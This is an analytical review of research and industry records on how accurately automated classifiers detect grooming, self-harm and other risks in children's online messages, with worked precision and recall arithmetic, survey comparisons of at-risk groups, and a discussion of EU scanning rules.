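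They also checked earlier models derived from decoys' chats, and Subramanyam and colleagues describe the result as a validation. This is fairly direct evidence that some of what researchers learned from decoys applies to real children. But an investigator already knows that the chats involve abuse and wants to find the important parts, while a messaging service has to find the abusive chats among millions of ordinary ones.

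The researchers also grouped conversations into those where the victim never complied with sexual requests, complied after a few conversations, or complied immediately. A decoy can't send a real picture, so the archive has no true counterpart to the third group. The training data for a detector built on decoy chats may therefore contain only long attempts at persuasion, which may be uncommon when a child complies immediately.

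Researchers at Purdue University (2018) worked with the sheriff's office in Ventura County, California, to study real chats between minors and offenders and develop a tool called CATT. It ranks cases by the risk that the offender will try to abuse a child in person, so that officers can investigate the highest-risk cases first. The researchers wanted data from other parts of the country because offenders elsewhere may write differently or use other strategies. Children's slang and dialect also vary by region, so the same caution applies to their messages.

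### Instagram messages that young people flagged

Police files contain only known cases, so they can't provide ordinary conversations for comparison. In *Sliding into My DMs*, Razi and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds from 150 people aged 13 to 21, who donated 15,547 private Instagram conversations and flagged 326 of them as sexually risky. The participants themselves, rather than outside adults, judged whether a conversation had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe.

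The best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning they scored a random risky conversation above a random safe one 88% of the time. Errors occurred on short messages with links or media, which contain few words to judge.

An AUC of 0.88 sounds better than it would feel to somebody reading the flags. Only 2.1% of the donated conversations were risky. If a detector has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, its precision at that base rate is

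$$\frac{0.021 \times 0.8}{0.021 \times 0.8 + 0.979 \times 0.2} \approx 0.08.$$

So about 8% of its flags would be right. These error rates are realistic for an AUC of 0.88, which corresponds to almost exactly this combination if the scores of risky and safe conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. The same assumption gives the results of stricter thresholds on the donated conversations.

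| False positive rate | Recall | Risky conversations flagged (of 326) | Safe conversations flagged (of 15,221) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80% | 261 | 3,044 | 8% |
| 5% | 51% | 165 | 761 | 18% |
| 1% | 25% | 83 | 152 | 35% |

At the most lenient threshold, each donor would get about 22 flags, fewer than two of them correct. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a private prompt asking a teenager whether to block a stranger, since a mistaken prompt does little harm. But a mistaken report to parents or the police does a great deal of harm, and even at the strictest threshold in the table, about two out of three flags would be wrong and three quarters of the risky conversations would go unflagged.

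Class balance matters when comparing this result with others. Researchers often discard safe conversations to balance the training data. Randomly discarding them from the test set too should leave AUC about the same, but on an evenly balanced test set, the precision of the detector with 80% recall would rise from 8% to 80%.

The base rate among all teenagers could also differ from 2.1%, because people who have had unpleasant experiences online may be more willing to donate their messages to a study of risk, or more reluctant to share the worst ones.

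### Risky conversations and grooming

"Sexually risky" is a much wider category than grooming. *From Ignoring Strangers’ Solicitations to Mutual Sexting with Friends* (2022) examined 156 Instagram conversations that 58 adolescents had flagged. The conversations involved strangers, acquaintances and friends, and the harm from strangers included solicitation, harassment and sexual spam. A bot that sends the same pornographic link to thousands of accounts is sexually risky, but it isn't grooming because it doesn't try to build a child's trust.

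Grooming must therefore have a base rate below 2.1% in such data. If one in ten of the 326 risky conversations were grooming (an invented share), the lenient detector would catch about 26 of them among its 3,305 flags. A reviewer looking for grooming would find one case in roughly every 127 flagged conversations.

These labels rely on the donors' own judgement. A teenager knows whether a message was unwelcome, whereas an outsider may misread it. But successful grooming can feel like friendship or love, and a young person who hasn't recognized it won't flag it, so the labels probably capture crude solicitation better than patient manipulation. None of the donors was under 13, the age group that makes the most spelling errors.

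### Signals that don't depend on spelling

Ali, Razi and colleagues (2023) tested in *Getting Meta* whether a detector could work without most of the text. Metadata, such as a conversation's length and how much each person writes, describes the conversation without revealing its words. Ali and colleagues found that metadata predicted risky conversations best, while language and media were more useful for distinguishing types of risk.

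Drexel University's *Machine Learning Can Help to Flag Risky Messages on Instagram* describes research that used more than 17,000 chats from 172 people aged 13 to 21. Risky conversations tended to be short and one-sided, and the system also considered whether anyone had sent images or links. The system was 87% accurate, which is impressive only if risky conversations made up far more than a few percent of the test set.

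A classifier that uses only metadata could help with children who misspell or mix languages, because their wording wouldn't affect it. It could also work where encryption hides the text from the service. But it would make errors about other people, such as a shy teenager whose chats are all short or a child whose aunt sends photos that never get a reply.

Risky conversations on Instagram were often short and one-sided, probably because many teenagers ignored or blocked the sender. In the decoy archive, the Perverted Justice volunteers kept the conversation going for 1,425 lines on average. If a detector trained on that archive learned to associate length with danger, the association would be wrong for most of what teenagers flagged. The winning PAN 2012 team's filter for short and one-sided segments would also discard many of these Instagram conversations before they reached a classifier.

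Conversation length may still be a useful warning sign for the most serious cases, because a child who is being groomed does reply. A service would probably need one detector for a stranger's first crude message and another for a relationship that develops over weeks. Averaging their results would hide which one works.

### Decoys and teenagers compared

The most direct comparison of decoys' writing with teenagers' comes from a Virginia Tech team, which compared Perverted Justice chats with sexually risky conversations from the Instagram Data Donation dataset. The team's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* reports that the decoys' language was very similar to the offenders' but very different from real teenagers'. The description gives no measurements, and Virginia Tech's *Project Overview* lists the study under 2026 without a place of publication.

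If the result holds up, it is a problem for systems that learn what a child sounds like from decoys, such as the one by Street and colleagues. Their model distinguished most decoys' messages from offenders', so the language must differ in some way. But that difference may be specific to Perverted Justice volunteers and the men they talked to, and may not distinguish real children from adults.

The comparison also has confounds. The decoys wrote in chat rooms, many of them in the 2000s, while the teenagers wrote on Instagram, where people send pictures, voice notes and reactions alongside text. Real teenagers in those two settings would probably write differently too. The decoys and offenders were also talking to each other in the same chat rooms, and people who chat together tend to pick up each other's style. To isolate the effect of pretending, researchers would need to compare decoys and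 real teenagers who used the same app in the same years.

In a simpler experiment, researchers with access to the donated conversations could run an existing decoy-trained detector on the thousands that young people did not flag. This would measure how often the detector mistakes ordinary teenage conversation, in the teenagers' own spelling and slang, for grooming.

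## Records from schools, games and messaging services

Schools, games and messaging services check far more writing by children than researchers have collected. Their staff review the messages that a classifier flags but seldom read the ones it passes, so their records can show its precision but rarely its recall. The records sometimes also show what happened to a child after a flag.

### Keyword alerts in school chats

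*Deep Learning Approaches to Detecting Safeguarding Concerns in Schoolchildren's Online Conversations* (Franklin and Ranasinghe, 2023) is an early study with a detailed breakdown of false alarms on children's own messages. It used alerts from Senso.cloud, a monitoring product that compares what pupils type with lists of keywords. When a pupil typed a listed word in a Microsoft Teams chat, the software saved the message for staff to review. The researchers drew 10,000 alerts at random from about a year of these records and dropped 1,148 that contained no text. A safeguarding specialist labelled the rest.

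The specialist judged 4,258 of the 8,852 messages (48%) to be real or possible concerns. The other 4,594 were false alarms.

| Reason for the false alarm | Example | Messages | Share of false alarms, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword inside another word | "gunna" | 1,590 | 35 |
| Harmless sense of a word | "I'm hardcore" | 1,252 | 27 |
| Strong language in a positive message | A swear word before "awesome" | 992 | 22 |
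| Schoolwork | A debate on gun control | 409 | 9 |
| Word in another language | French "en retard" (late) | 194 | 4 |
| Copied text | Song lyrics | 157 | 3 |

"Gunna", a nonstandard spelling of "going to", caused a false alarm because it contains "gun". But standard words such as "begun" also contain "gun", and the study has no separate count for respellings. The 194 foreign-language alerts are a small share of the total, though they could be a large share of what bilingual pupils wrote in their other language.

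Franklin and Ranasinghe then trained classifiers to separate real concerns from false alarms. The best one, a version of RoBERTa, removed 87% of the false alarms in the test data but also discarded 20% of the real concerns. The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.87, which should be the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, but those scores average 0.84. A simpler model that builds words from fragments scored 0.82, while the same design with whole-word representations scored 0.74. The researchers take this as a sign that fragments help with text-speak.

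Franklin and Ranasinghe also state that they "cannot comment on recall", because the software saved only messages that contained a keyword. A message like "i dont wana be hear any mor" might not match any keyword, so it would never have entered the dataset. They warn that the counts don't reflect how the current version of the product performs, because the alerts came from an older one.

### Alerts in American schools

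Newer products use machine learning as well as keywords. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils. Ten said they use AI to flag activity, and only six said they have a team that reviews the flags. Gaggle, one of the largest companies, scans emails, documents, chats and images. It covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts, according to Cai (2026) in *Beyond the Classroom*.

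The most useful independent count comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports the Associated Press's finding, from the district's records, that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues. Over 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One former student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

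The figure of just over a third may overstate the classifier's own precision, because reviewers may already have removed some false alarms. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that "trained safety professionals" remove false positives before a school receives an alert, although Lawrence students allege in a lawsuit that outside contractors do this work. On the other hand, officials may have dismissed some alerts that deserved attention, which would make the figure too low. Officials also say that the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

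Other published figures measure different things. An investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, republished by Value the Markets as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, counted flagged students in Vancouver, Washington. Police and school safety officers in Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, reported how many alerts led to involuntary psychiatric examinations. GoGuardian, a competitor of Gaggle, publishes totals for Beacon, its product for detecting self-harm and violence.

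| Source of the alerts | Period | Alerts | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaggle, Lawrence | 10 months | Over 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Gaggle, Polk County | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalizations |
| Gaggle, Vancouver | 1 year | Nearly 2,200 students flagged, about 10% of enrolment | No count of real emergencies |
| GoGuardian Beacon, all customers | 2025 | Over 122,000 for "active planning" | GoGuardian escalated over 7,000 |

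About one in seven of the Polk County alerts led to a hospitalization, but a hospitalization doesn't prove that the alert was right or that the child benefited. A civil rights lawyer told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic. GoGuardian's ratio of 6% is neither precision nor recall, because an alert that the company didn't escalate could have been a real emergency, and one that it did escalate could have been a false alarm.

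The consequences of a false alarm depend heavily on the adults who receive it. In Tennessee, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged the message. The police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Her mother said the joke was wrong but that the conversation showed it was no threat. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended. Both a better classifier and the people who decided to arrest her could have taken the preceding messages into account.

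False alarms also leave copies of private writing in school files. The Independent reports that Vancouver's school district accidentally gave journalists almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which had been online without a password.

The companies' own measures of success are weak evidence of accuracy. Gaggle said it saved 1,408 lives in one year. According to Education Week (2021), that figure is based on reports from districts or on flagged text with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Nobody can know how many of those students would have died without an alert. The same problem applies to GoGuardian's claim that Beacon has prevented physical harm to 18,623 students since March 2020. GoGuardian (2025) also cites a study that found youth suicide rates 26% lower, but even a sound comparison of suicide rates would not show how many warnings the classifier missed.

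Independent assessments are less favourable. Prince and a colleague at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed tens of thousands of GoGuardian results from public records and found far more false positives than accurate flags. The analysis mostly covers websites pupils visited, so it is weak evidence of how well GoGuardian handles their writing. WHYY, a public broadcaster, cites two policy groups that found no outside research showing that monitoring tools accurately identify students at risk.

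None of these counts separates pupils by spelling ability or by whether they speak English at home. A district with the original alerts could check whether false alarms are more common among badly spelled messages, but the alerts alone would not show whether Gaggle misses more real warnings when children misspell them.

### Roblox's chat filter

The game platform Roblox has published more about its methods than about its errors. Roblox (2025) reports 6.1 billion chat messages a day from more than 111 million users. A filter blocks inappropriate messages and personal details such as phone numbers, and it applies strict rules to chat between users who have not verified their age. Roblox does not let users send each other images.

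Roblox calls its policies "extremely conservative" and acknowledges that no system is perfect, but it gives no recall or false positive rate for the filter. Some users deliberately change the spelling of words to get past it, which gives the company a reason to treat odd spellings as suspicious, even though children also misspell words by accident.

Outsiders can more easily test Roblox's classifier for personal information. ROOST, which distributes open safety tools and has Roblox as a founding member, announced the release of the classifier together with a benchmark. A good score on the benchmark would show that the classifier recognizes attempts to share or request personal details, but not how well Roblox detects bullying or self-harm.

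### How Sentinel scores a series of messages

Roblox has used its Sentinel system to find possible grooming since late 2024, and released the code in August 2025. Sentinel looks for a pattern across one user's messages, because a single message such as "Where are you from?" may be innocent or an early step in grooming.

Roblox's Sentinel system compares each new message with two collections of past chat. One comes from users with a long record of harmless behaviour, and the other holds 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators had removed for endangering children. Sentinel turns the message into numbers that represent its meaning, measures which collection it is closer to, and ignores it if it resembles neither. This approach suits harms with too few examples to train an ordinary classifier, according to InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful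 to Kids* (2025).

An average over all of a user's messages would hide a few dangerous ones among hundreds of harmless ones. Sentinel therefore also measures skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. For $n$ message scores $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}\right)^3.$$

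Suppose two users each send 100 messages, scored from 0 to 1. The first has 97 messages at 0 and three at 1, while the second has 50 at 0 and 50 at 0.06. Both average 0.03, but the first has a skewness of about 5.5 and the second has a skewness of 0. A user with 970 messages at 0 and 30 at 1 also has a skewness of about 5.5, so sending more messages doesn't by itself raise skewness.

Skewness can't be the only test, though. A user with one risky message in 100 would score 9.8, higher than the user with three, and if half of a user's messages were risky, the score would be 0. Roblox says that one message is not enough to flag a user, and that strong overall similarity to harmful chats can also trigger a flag. Analysts, many of them former FBI or CIA agents, investigate the flagged users.

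Sentinel's collection of harmless chat probably helps it handle children's writing. The collection contains Roblox players' own slang and style, so Sentinel should be less likely to wrongly flag ordinary teenage chat than a detector whose harmless examples came from polished dialogues. The harmful collection is weaker because it holds only cases that moderators had already found. If a groomer's message is in slang or a language that the 13,000 harmful examples don't cover, it may resemble neither collection, and Sentinel would then not flag it.

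### What Sentinel has found

Roblox says that Sentinel helped its staff send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025. At 6.1 billion messages a day, that is roughly one report for every 900 million messages. These figures don't include the number of flags that analysts rejected, so they don't show Sentinel's precision.

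Roblox also attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach. This figure does not measure Sentinel's recall, for two reasons. Sentinel might have caught some of the other 65% if players had not reported them first, which would raise its share of known cases. The figure also excludes cases that nobody detected, which would lower its true recall.

Roblox (2025) describes Sentinel on its code page as a "high-recall candidate generator" that accepts some false positives to avoid misses. High recall is a design goal, and the page gives no measured figure for it. Nobody seems to have independently tested Sentinel on real chats either. Anyone can run the code, but a meaningful test would need conversations from offenders and ordinary children on the platform.

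Lawsuits provide some outside evidence of possible failures. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) describes several that accuse Roblox of failing to protect children, including one in Iowa involving a 13-year-old girl and an adult predator. These are allegations, and a missed case could be due to faulty age checks or human review rather than a text classifier.

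### A running risk score at MovieStarPlanet

MovieStarPlanet, a Danish game for children and teenagers with 10 million monthly users, uses a grooming detector called Amanda. According to Undark's *To Curb Online Sexual Abuse of Children, Experts Look to AI*, Amanda gives each conversation a risk score and updates it with every message. A question such as "Are you home alone, sweetie?" might raise the score from seven to nine. If the score passes a threshold, the system deletes messages and alerts a moderator.

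The developers say that the system accurately recognized predatory conversations within 40 messages on average when they first tested it in 2019. Nobody has independently verified this, and the average leaves out conversations that the system never detected. The original training data came from decoy chats. The developers later added customers' data and signed an agreement to use chat logs from Norwegian police investigations, which should make the training data more realistic. Their final dataset has about 28,000 conversations but only hundreds of predators.

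### Error rates reported in Europe

European law has required companies that voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse to report their errors. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects these reports' figures for 2023 and 2024 from five companies. Only Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported on detecting grooming. The other companies' figures cover images and videos.

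| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What counted as an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Automatic flags that reviewers did not confirm |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed on appeal |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Decisions reversed, as a share of items acted on |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | Too little data |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action |

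Comparing the companies' rates means little because they counted such different things. Meta's rate includes only mistakes that somebody corrected, so it leaves out users who never appealed. Google's rate is for software that compares files with known abuse images, which is far easier than judging whether a conversation is grooming. LinkedIn's rate is zero because it received no appeals and so had no reversals to count.

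Yubo reports 87% accuracy in detecting grooming, which is the closest thing to a published error rate for this task on a service that many young people use. The figure is actually precision, since moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases. The European Commission lists it alongside a 92% accuracy from academic research, but accuracy is a different measure and is not very informative where grooming is rare.

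The fall from 20% to 13% could mean that Yubo's classifier improved, or only that Yubo raised the threshold for flagging. Suppose a service has 1,000 grooming chats. At a low threshold, it catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 200 harmless chats, so 20% of its flags are wrong. At a higher threshold, it catches 400 and wrongly flags 60, so 13% are wrong. The error rate falls, but the service now misses 600 grooming chats instead of 200.

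Yubo's counts fit either explanation. The company suspended 6,780 EU accounts for soliciting or sexually exploiting children in 2023 and identified 3,742 cases of solicitation in 2024. But the figures are hard to compare because they count different things (accounts and cases), and the lower 2024 figure may also reflect offenders leaving the service.

NCMEC's totals are also a poor measure of missed grooming, because they depend on what companies look for as well as on what offenders do. Its grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Over the same period, its reports of all kinds from chat, messaging and email services fell by about two-thirds, partly because services moved to end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

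The Commission notes, as it did in its previous report, that the companies' data are hard to compare. The error figures are not broken down by language or age, so it is impossible to tell from them whether Yubo's moderators reject more flags on chats in Polish than in French, or on chats with 13-year-olds than with 17-year-olds.

### The law since July 2026

The legal basis for this scanning lapsed for several months in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), members rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, and the old regulation expired on 3 April. In July, members voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications from a new version, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that EU countries adopted the temporary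 rules on 23 July, with WhatsApp and Signal exempt.

The EU's temporary rules on detecting child sexual abuse online end on 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Scanning remains voluntary. Negotiations on a permanent law began in December 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2026) and had not finished when the extension passed.

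Those rules, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), allow companies to scan text only for patterns that point to concrete suspicions of abuse. For grooming, the suspicion should rest on risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. The technology should also be unable to "deduce the substance of the content". A language model that interprets a whole conversation may be the best way to handle slang and hints, but it isn't obvious how it would satisfy that condition.

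Companies must again report the number and share of false positives, but they don't have to report missed cases. A company can therefore improve every accuracy figure it has to publish by flagging less.

### Guessing whether a user is under 18

A chatbot company has to decide whether a user is a child before it can apply protections for children. Users can easily enter a false date of birth, so some companies, including OpenAI, use a classifier to estimate from a person's activity whether they are under 18. This is called age prediction. The classifier may use what the person writes about, how they write, and when they use the service. If the score passes a threshold, the service switches to stricter rules. Roblox instead estimates age from the user's face before it allows freer chat.

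Errors in age prediction affect every safeguard that depends on it. In simulated conversations by Mock and colleagues, instructions that gave the teenager's age and asked for extra care cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. If an age predictor recognized 80% of teenagers and switched on those instructions for them, the average failure rate would be about 29%, but the rate for the other 20% would still be 43.3%.

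The threshold also determines how many adults get a teenager's version. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the predictor correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of adults. Half of the people it flags would then be adults. A company that worries about complaints from adults could raise the threshold, but the predictor would then miss more children.

Published evidence on guessing age from writing is limited. Street and colleagues trained their adult-or-child classifier with adult decoys' messages as the examples of children's writing, and it was much less accurate on a second set of chats. Undark describes a 2023 thesis by Oliver Tverrå, who tried to predict age and gender from typing rhythm and accuracy in data from 56 people. The model needed more than 1,600 keystrokes, or more than 50 messages at about 30 keystrokes each, to reach 87.5% accuracy on gender. Tverrå said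 the algorithm was not robust enough.

Childish spelling might help age prediction systems recognize children. A ten-year-old who writes "2moro" could be easier to identify as a child than a 16-year-old who writes like an adult. However, an adult with dyslexia or limited English could be mistaken for a child. These are guesses, and there seem to be no public figures on how age prediction errors vary with spelling or language.

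### Why recall stays unknown

To measure recall, a service would have to find the harmful messages that its classifier missed. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 80% of those. In a million messages, it would miss 200 harmful ones among about 999,000 others. A reviewer would have to read around 5,000 passed messages to find one miss, and about 500,000 to find 100. For grooming, which is much rarer, the numbers would be far larger. Almost everything the reviewer read would be children's private, harmless conversation.

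Reviewing only messages that scored just below the threshold takes less work, and misses should be more common among them. But a classifier that fails to recognize a misspelled plea for help may score it close to zero, so this sample would leave out the errors that matter most here.

Services can also take cases they learned about in another way, such as from a child's complaint or a police investigation, and check how many the classifier had flagged. If it had flagged 40 of 100 such cases, its recall on cases of that kind would be about 40%. Its recall across all cases would be lower if reported cases are the easiest to detect. The count would also leave out children who don't recognize grooming or are afraid to report it.

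Some companies probably know more than they publish. Google told the Commission that it monitors its detection tools for both precision and recall, but the figures it supplied cover only false positives.

The lack of data on missed messages also affects later versions of a classifier. Senso's dataset contains only messages with a listed keyword, and analysts' decisions on flagged cases help update Sentinel's examples. If a system doesn't flag a certain kind of misspelling or slang, reviewers never see those messages, and they never become training examples. The classifier can then improve on the kinds of messages it already catches while still missing messages from the same children.

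## Which children face the most harm, and whether classifiers serve them worse

If a classifier keeps missing messages from the same children, it matters who those children are. Many people suspect that classifiers give the weakest protection to the children who most need it. That suspicion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Exposure:** some groups of children face more harm online. A survey can show this if it puts the same questions to children inside and outside the group.
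- **Writing:** children in those groups write differently. To show this, researchers need messages from both groups, at the same ages and from the same app.
- **Errors:** classifiers make more mistakes on their writing. To show this, researchers need reliably labelled messages from both groups, and the recall and false positive rate of one classifier at one threshold for each group.

All three also have to be true of the same children. If gay teenagers receive the most abuse but seven-year-olds make the most spelling mistakes, the suspicion could be wrong about both groups.

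### Exposure to harm

Four recent surveys compare groups of children. In *Every Child Safe Online* (2026), the British nonprofit Internet Matters compares 390 children with additional needs, such as a disability or special educational support, with 871 others. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked 2,302 children aged 10 to 17 whether anyone had attacked them online out of hatred for some part of their identity (*How common are personal experiences of online hate among children in Australia?*). Thorn, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Britain's statistics office surveyed 6,031 children aged 10 to 15 in England and Wales, and asked those aged 13 to 15 about sexual messages (ONS, 2026).

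| Survey | Experience | Group | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Matters | Any online harm | Additional needs, 79% | Others, 63% |
| Internet Matters | Bullied by strangers | Additional needs, 28% | Others, 15% |
| eSafety | Target of online hate | Trans and gender-diverse, 74% | All children, 27% |
| eSafety | Target of online hate | Gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse teens, 60% | All children, 27% |
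| eSafety | Target of online hate | Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, 50% | All children, 27% |
| eSafety | Target of online hate | Disability, 43% | All children, 27% |
| eSafety | Target of online hate | Non-English-speaking background, 32% | All children, 27% |
| Thorn | Online sexual interaction with an adult | LGBTQ+, 38% | Others, 21% |
| Thorn | Online sexual interaction with an adult | Ages 13–17, 28% | Ages 9–12, 14% |
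| ONS | Sexual message in the past year | Age 15, 16% | Age 13, 7% |

Disabled children and children with additional needs report more harm than other children in both Britain and Australia. In the British survey, the gap is mostly in how other people treat them. Of the children with additional needs, 26% had received abusive messages from people they knew, compared with 12% of the others, but the two groups were about equally likely to have seen something untrue (35% and 38%). Time online probably explains part of the gap. Children with additional needs spend about 120 minutes a week in forums and chat rooms and the others about 70, a ratio of 1.7, which is close to the ratio of 1.9 for bullying by strangers.

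An Omani study, *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*, found that pupils with atypical development had lower odds of being cyberbullied. Only three of those pupils met its criterion for being cyberbullied, so it is only weak evidence against the larger surveys.

The gaps are widest for LGBTQ+ children, but the samples are small. Thorn's 38% comes from 80 respondents, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way. The 74% for trans and gender-diverse children comes from 54 respondents. eSafety's *How common is cyberbullying among children in Australia?* found a gap in the same direction in a larger sample, where 81% of 83 trans and gender-diverse children had been bullied, compared with 53% of all children. Thorn recruited children through their parents, which probably left out some LGBTQ+ teenagers whose parents don't accept them.

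Racial groups are harder to rank by how much harm they face. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 6% of white children and 1% of Black children said that somebody had threatened to share a sexual image of them, but two years earlier the figure was about 5% for both groups.

Children from non-English-speaking backgrounds are the group in the table most likely to write in a second language, and their extra exposure is small. When eSafety looked only at the past year, it found no significant difference in exposure between them and children from English-speaking backgrounds.

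Differences by age are evidence against the suspicion that classifiers work worse for the children who face the most harm. Exposure to sexual messages rises through the early teens, when children already misspell only a few percent of words. Younger children are also at risk, though. In eSafety's *Online sexual victimisation of children and young people in Australia* (2024), a survey of 3,500 people aged 16 to 24, a quarter of those who had been victims said an adult had solicited them online before they were 13.

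### Poverty, mental health and care

The evidence on poverty is more about behaviour than harm. EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*, which uses data from 29,169 children in 19 countries, reports that children from poorer homes were twice as likely as better-off children to look for new contacts online, or to share information about themselves where strangers could see it. This may put them at more risk, but the researchers warn that exposure doesn't automatically mean harm.

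Country can matter as much as any of these characteristics. In the network's main report, EU Kids Online (2026), the share of children who encounter hateful messages at least monthly ranges from 15% in Ireland to 40% in Serbia. Developers have far less Serbian than English text to train on, so Serbian children could plausibly both see more hateful messages than Irish children and be protected by weaker classifiers.

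The role of mental health is difficult to study because poor mental health can be both a cause and an effect of grooming. Schittenhelm, Gámez-Guadix and Wachs (2026), in *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents*, describe a possible loop in which grooming makes a child depressed, and depression makes the child look vulnerable to the next offender. They followed Spanish adolescents for a year to examine this, but only 688 of the original 1,937 remained in the analysis, mainly because of dropout. If the most distressed teenagers were more likely to drop out, the sample would understate the problem. Which came first hardly matters for a classifier, because the child is at risk and may be writing in distress in either case.

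The Child Mind Institute's *Negative online experiences are common but often go unreported* covers 1,009 Americans aged 9 to 15 with a history of mental health or neurodevelopmental conditions. More than one in four had a negative online experience in the past year. The study included no children without such a history, so this figure can't show whether the participants fared worse than other children.

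The ONS survey leaves out children in residential care. In an older British survey of 2,988 young people, children in care were almost twice as likely as others to be cyberbullied, according to The Independent's *Vulnerable children at risk of becoming 'lost in digital space', report warns*.

Some published ratios are much higher. Internet Matters' *Refuge and Risk*, an older report on more than 6,500 vulnerable British children, says that some are up to seven times more likely to face particular dangers. That is the largest ratio across many groups and dangers, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate the difference. In one of the widest gaps, 31% of young people with eating disorders reported "often" seeing content about suicide, compared with 4% of those without vulnerabilities, according to TeachingTimes' *Refuge and Risk*. Text classifiers don't check the pictures and video that make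 up much of a teenager's feed.

A group can have a higher rate of harm and still contain a minority of the victims. The percentages in *Every Child Safe Online* imply that strangers had bullied about 109 of the children with additional needs and about 131 of the others. *Associations between online child sexual solicitation and abuse and offline child maltreatment* found that about 85% of victims of online solicitation had experienced mainly the online abuse, while 15% had experienced many kinds of abuse. A service that protected only children already known to be vulnerable would miss most of the victims.

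### Differences in writing

The surveys group children by identity, diagnosis or background, none of which measures how they write. "Additional needs", for example, covers both a child with dyslexia and a child with epilepsy who spells perfectly. There is no obvious reason for gay or trans teenagers to misspell more than others. Classifiers are more likely to fail them by wrongly flagging reclaimed words and posts about their own lives.

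Some conditions, such as dyslexia and developmental language disorder, affect writing directly. Developmental language disorder is a lasting difficulty with understanding or using language that isn't explained by another cause, such as hearing loss. Children with the disorder tend to write shorter texts, misspell more and leave off word endings such as "-ed".

In an invented example, such a child writes "he say not tell mum, he do it when she work". Every word is spelled correctly, so a spelling corrector would change nothing. But a reader can't tell who "he" is, what he does, or whether it has already happened. A human moderator could ask the child, but a classifier has to score the message as it stands, and without earlier messages that score may be low.

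Children learning a second language may also drop words or endings, carry over grammar from their first language, or use a word from it when they don't know the English one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, text imitating learners' English lowered a strong model's exam score much more than typos did, so grammar and vocabulary may matter more than spelling for safety classifiers too. But many children from non-English-speaking homes grew up with English at school and write it as well as their classmates, so a survey that records only family background will overstate how many children write like learners.

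On poverty, the Flemish chats link non-standard words to social background, but the comparison mixes class, schooling and home language.

Distress could change how any child writes. A frightened child might type faster, make more mistakes and explain less. Some changes might help a classifier, since studies of adults have linked depression to heavier use of "I" and "me". To separate the effects of distress from ordinary differences between children, researchers would have to compare messages the same child wrote when calm and when upset.

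The usual samples of children's writing are poorly suited to these questions, because they lean towards children who write without special difficulty.

### Classifier errors by group

A direct test would check, for instance, whether a classifier that catches 80% of self-harm messages from typical spellers also catches 80% from children with dyslexia. The main studies and records of young people's own messages lack the data for this test. The YouthSafe study had too few donors to compare groups, and the published records from schools and companies don't show recall or break down errors by group.

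The indirect evidence comes from tests on text with added typos, adults' dialects or mixed languages. Performance losses ranged from almost none to very large, depending on the classifier. It is therefore plausible that some products work less well for children with dyslexia or limited English, but the size of that gap can't be estimated from these tests.

The surveys also mostly measure messages written by someone other than the child surveyed. eSafety reports that, among Australian children who had been targets of online hate, 52% said a teenager was behind the most recent case, 23% said an adult, and 14% said a child of 12 or younger. Whether a classifier catches these messages depends on the attacker's writing, so a disabled 13-year-old's own spelling doesn't affect whether it recognizes an insult sent to them.

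A child's own writing matters most when the child asks for help or reveals something, and some children do this with chatbots. In Thorn's survey, 31% of the American children who had used a chatbot had asked one for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them. Internet Matters found that 82% of British children with additional needs use chatbots, compared with 64% of other children, and that 16% use them for companionship, compared with 4%. The three claims are therefore most likely to all hold for children with language difficulties who confide in chatbots, so tests of errors by group should probably start with these children.

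### The arithmetic of missed harm

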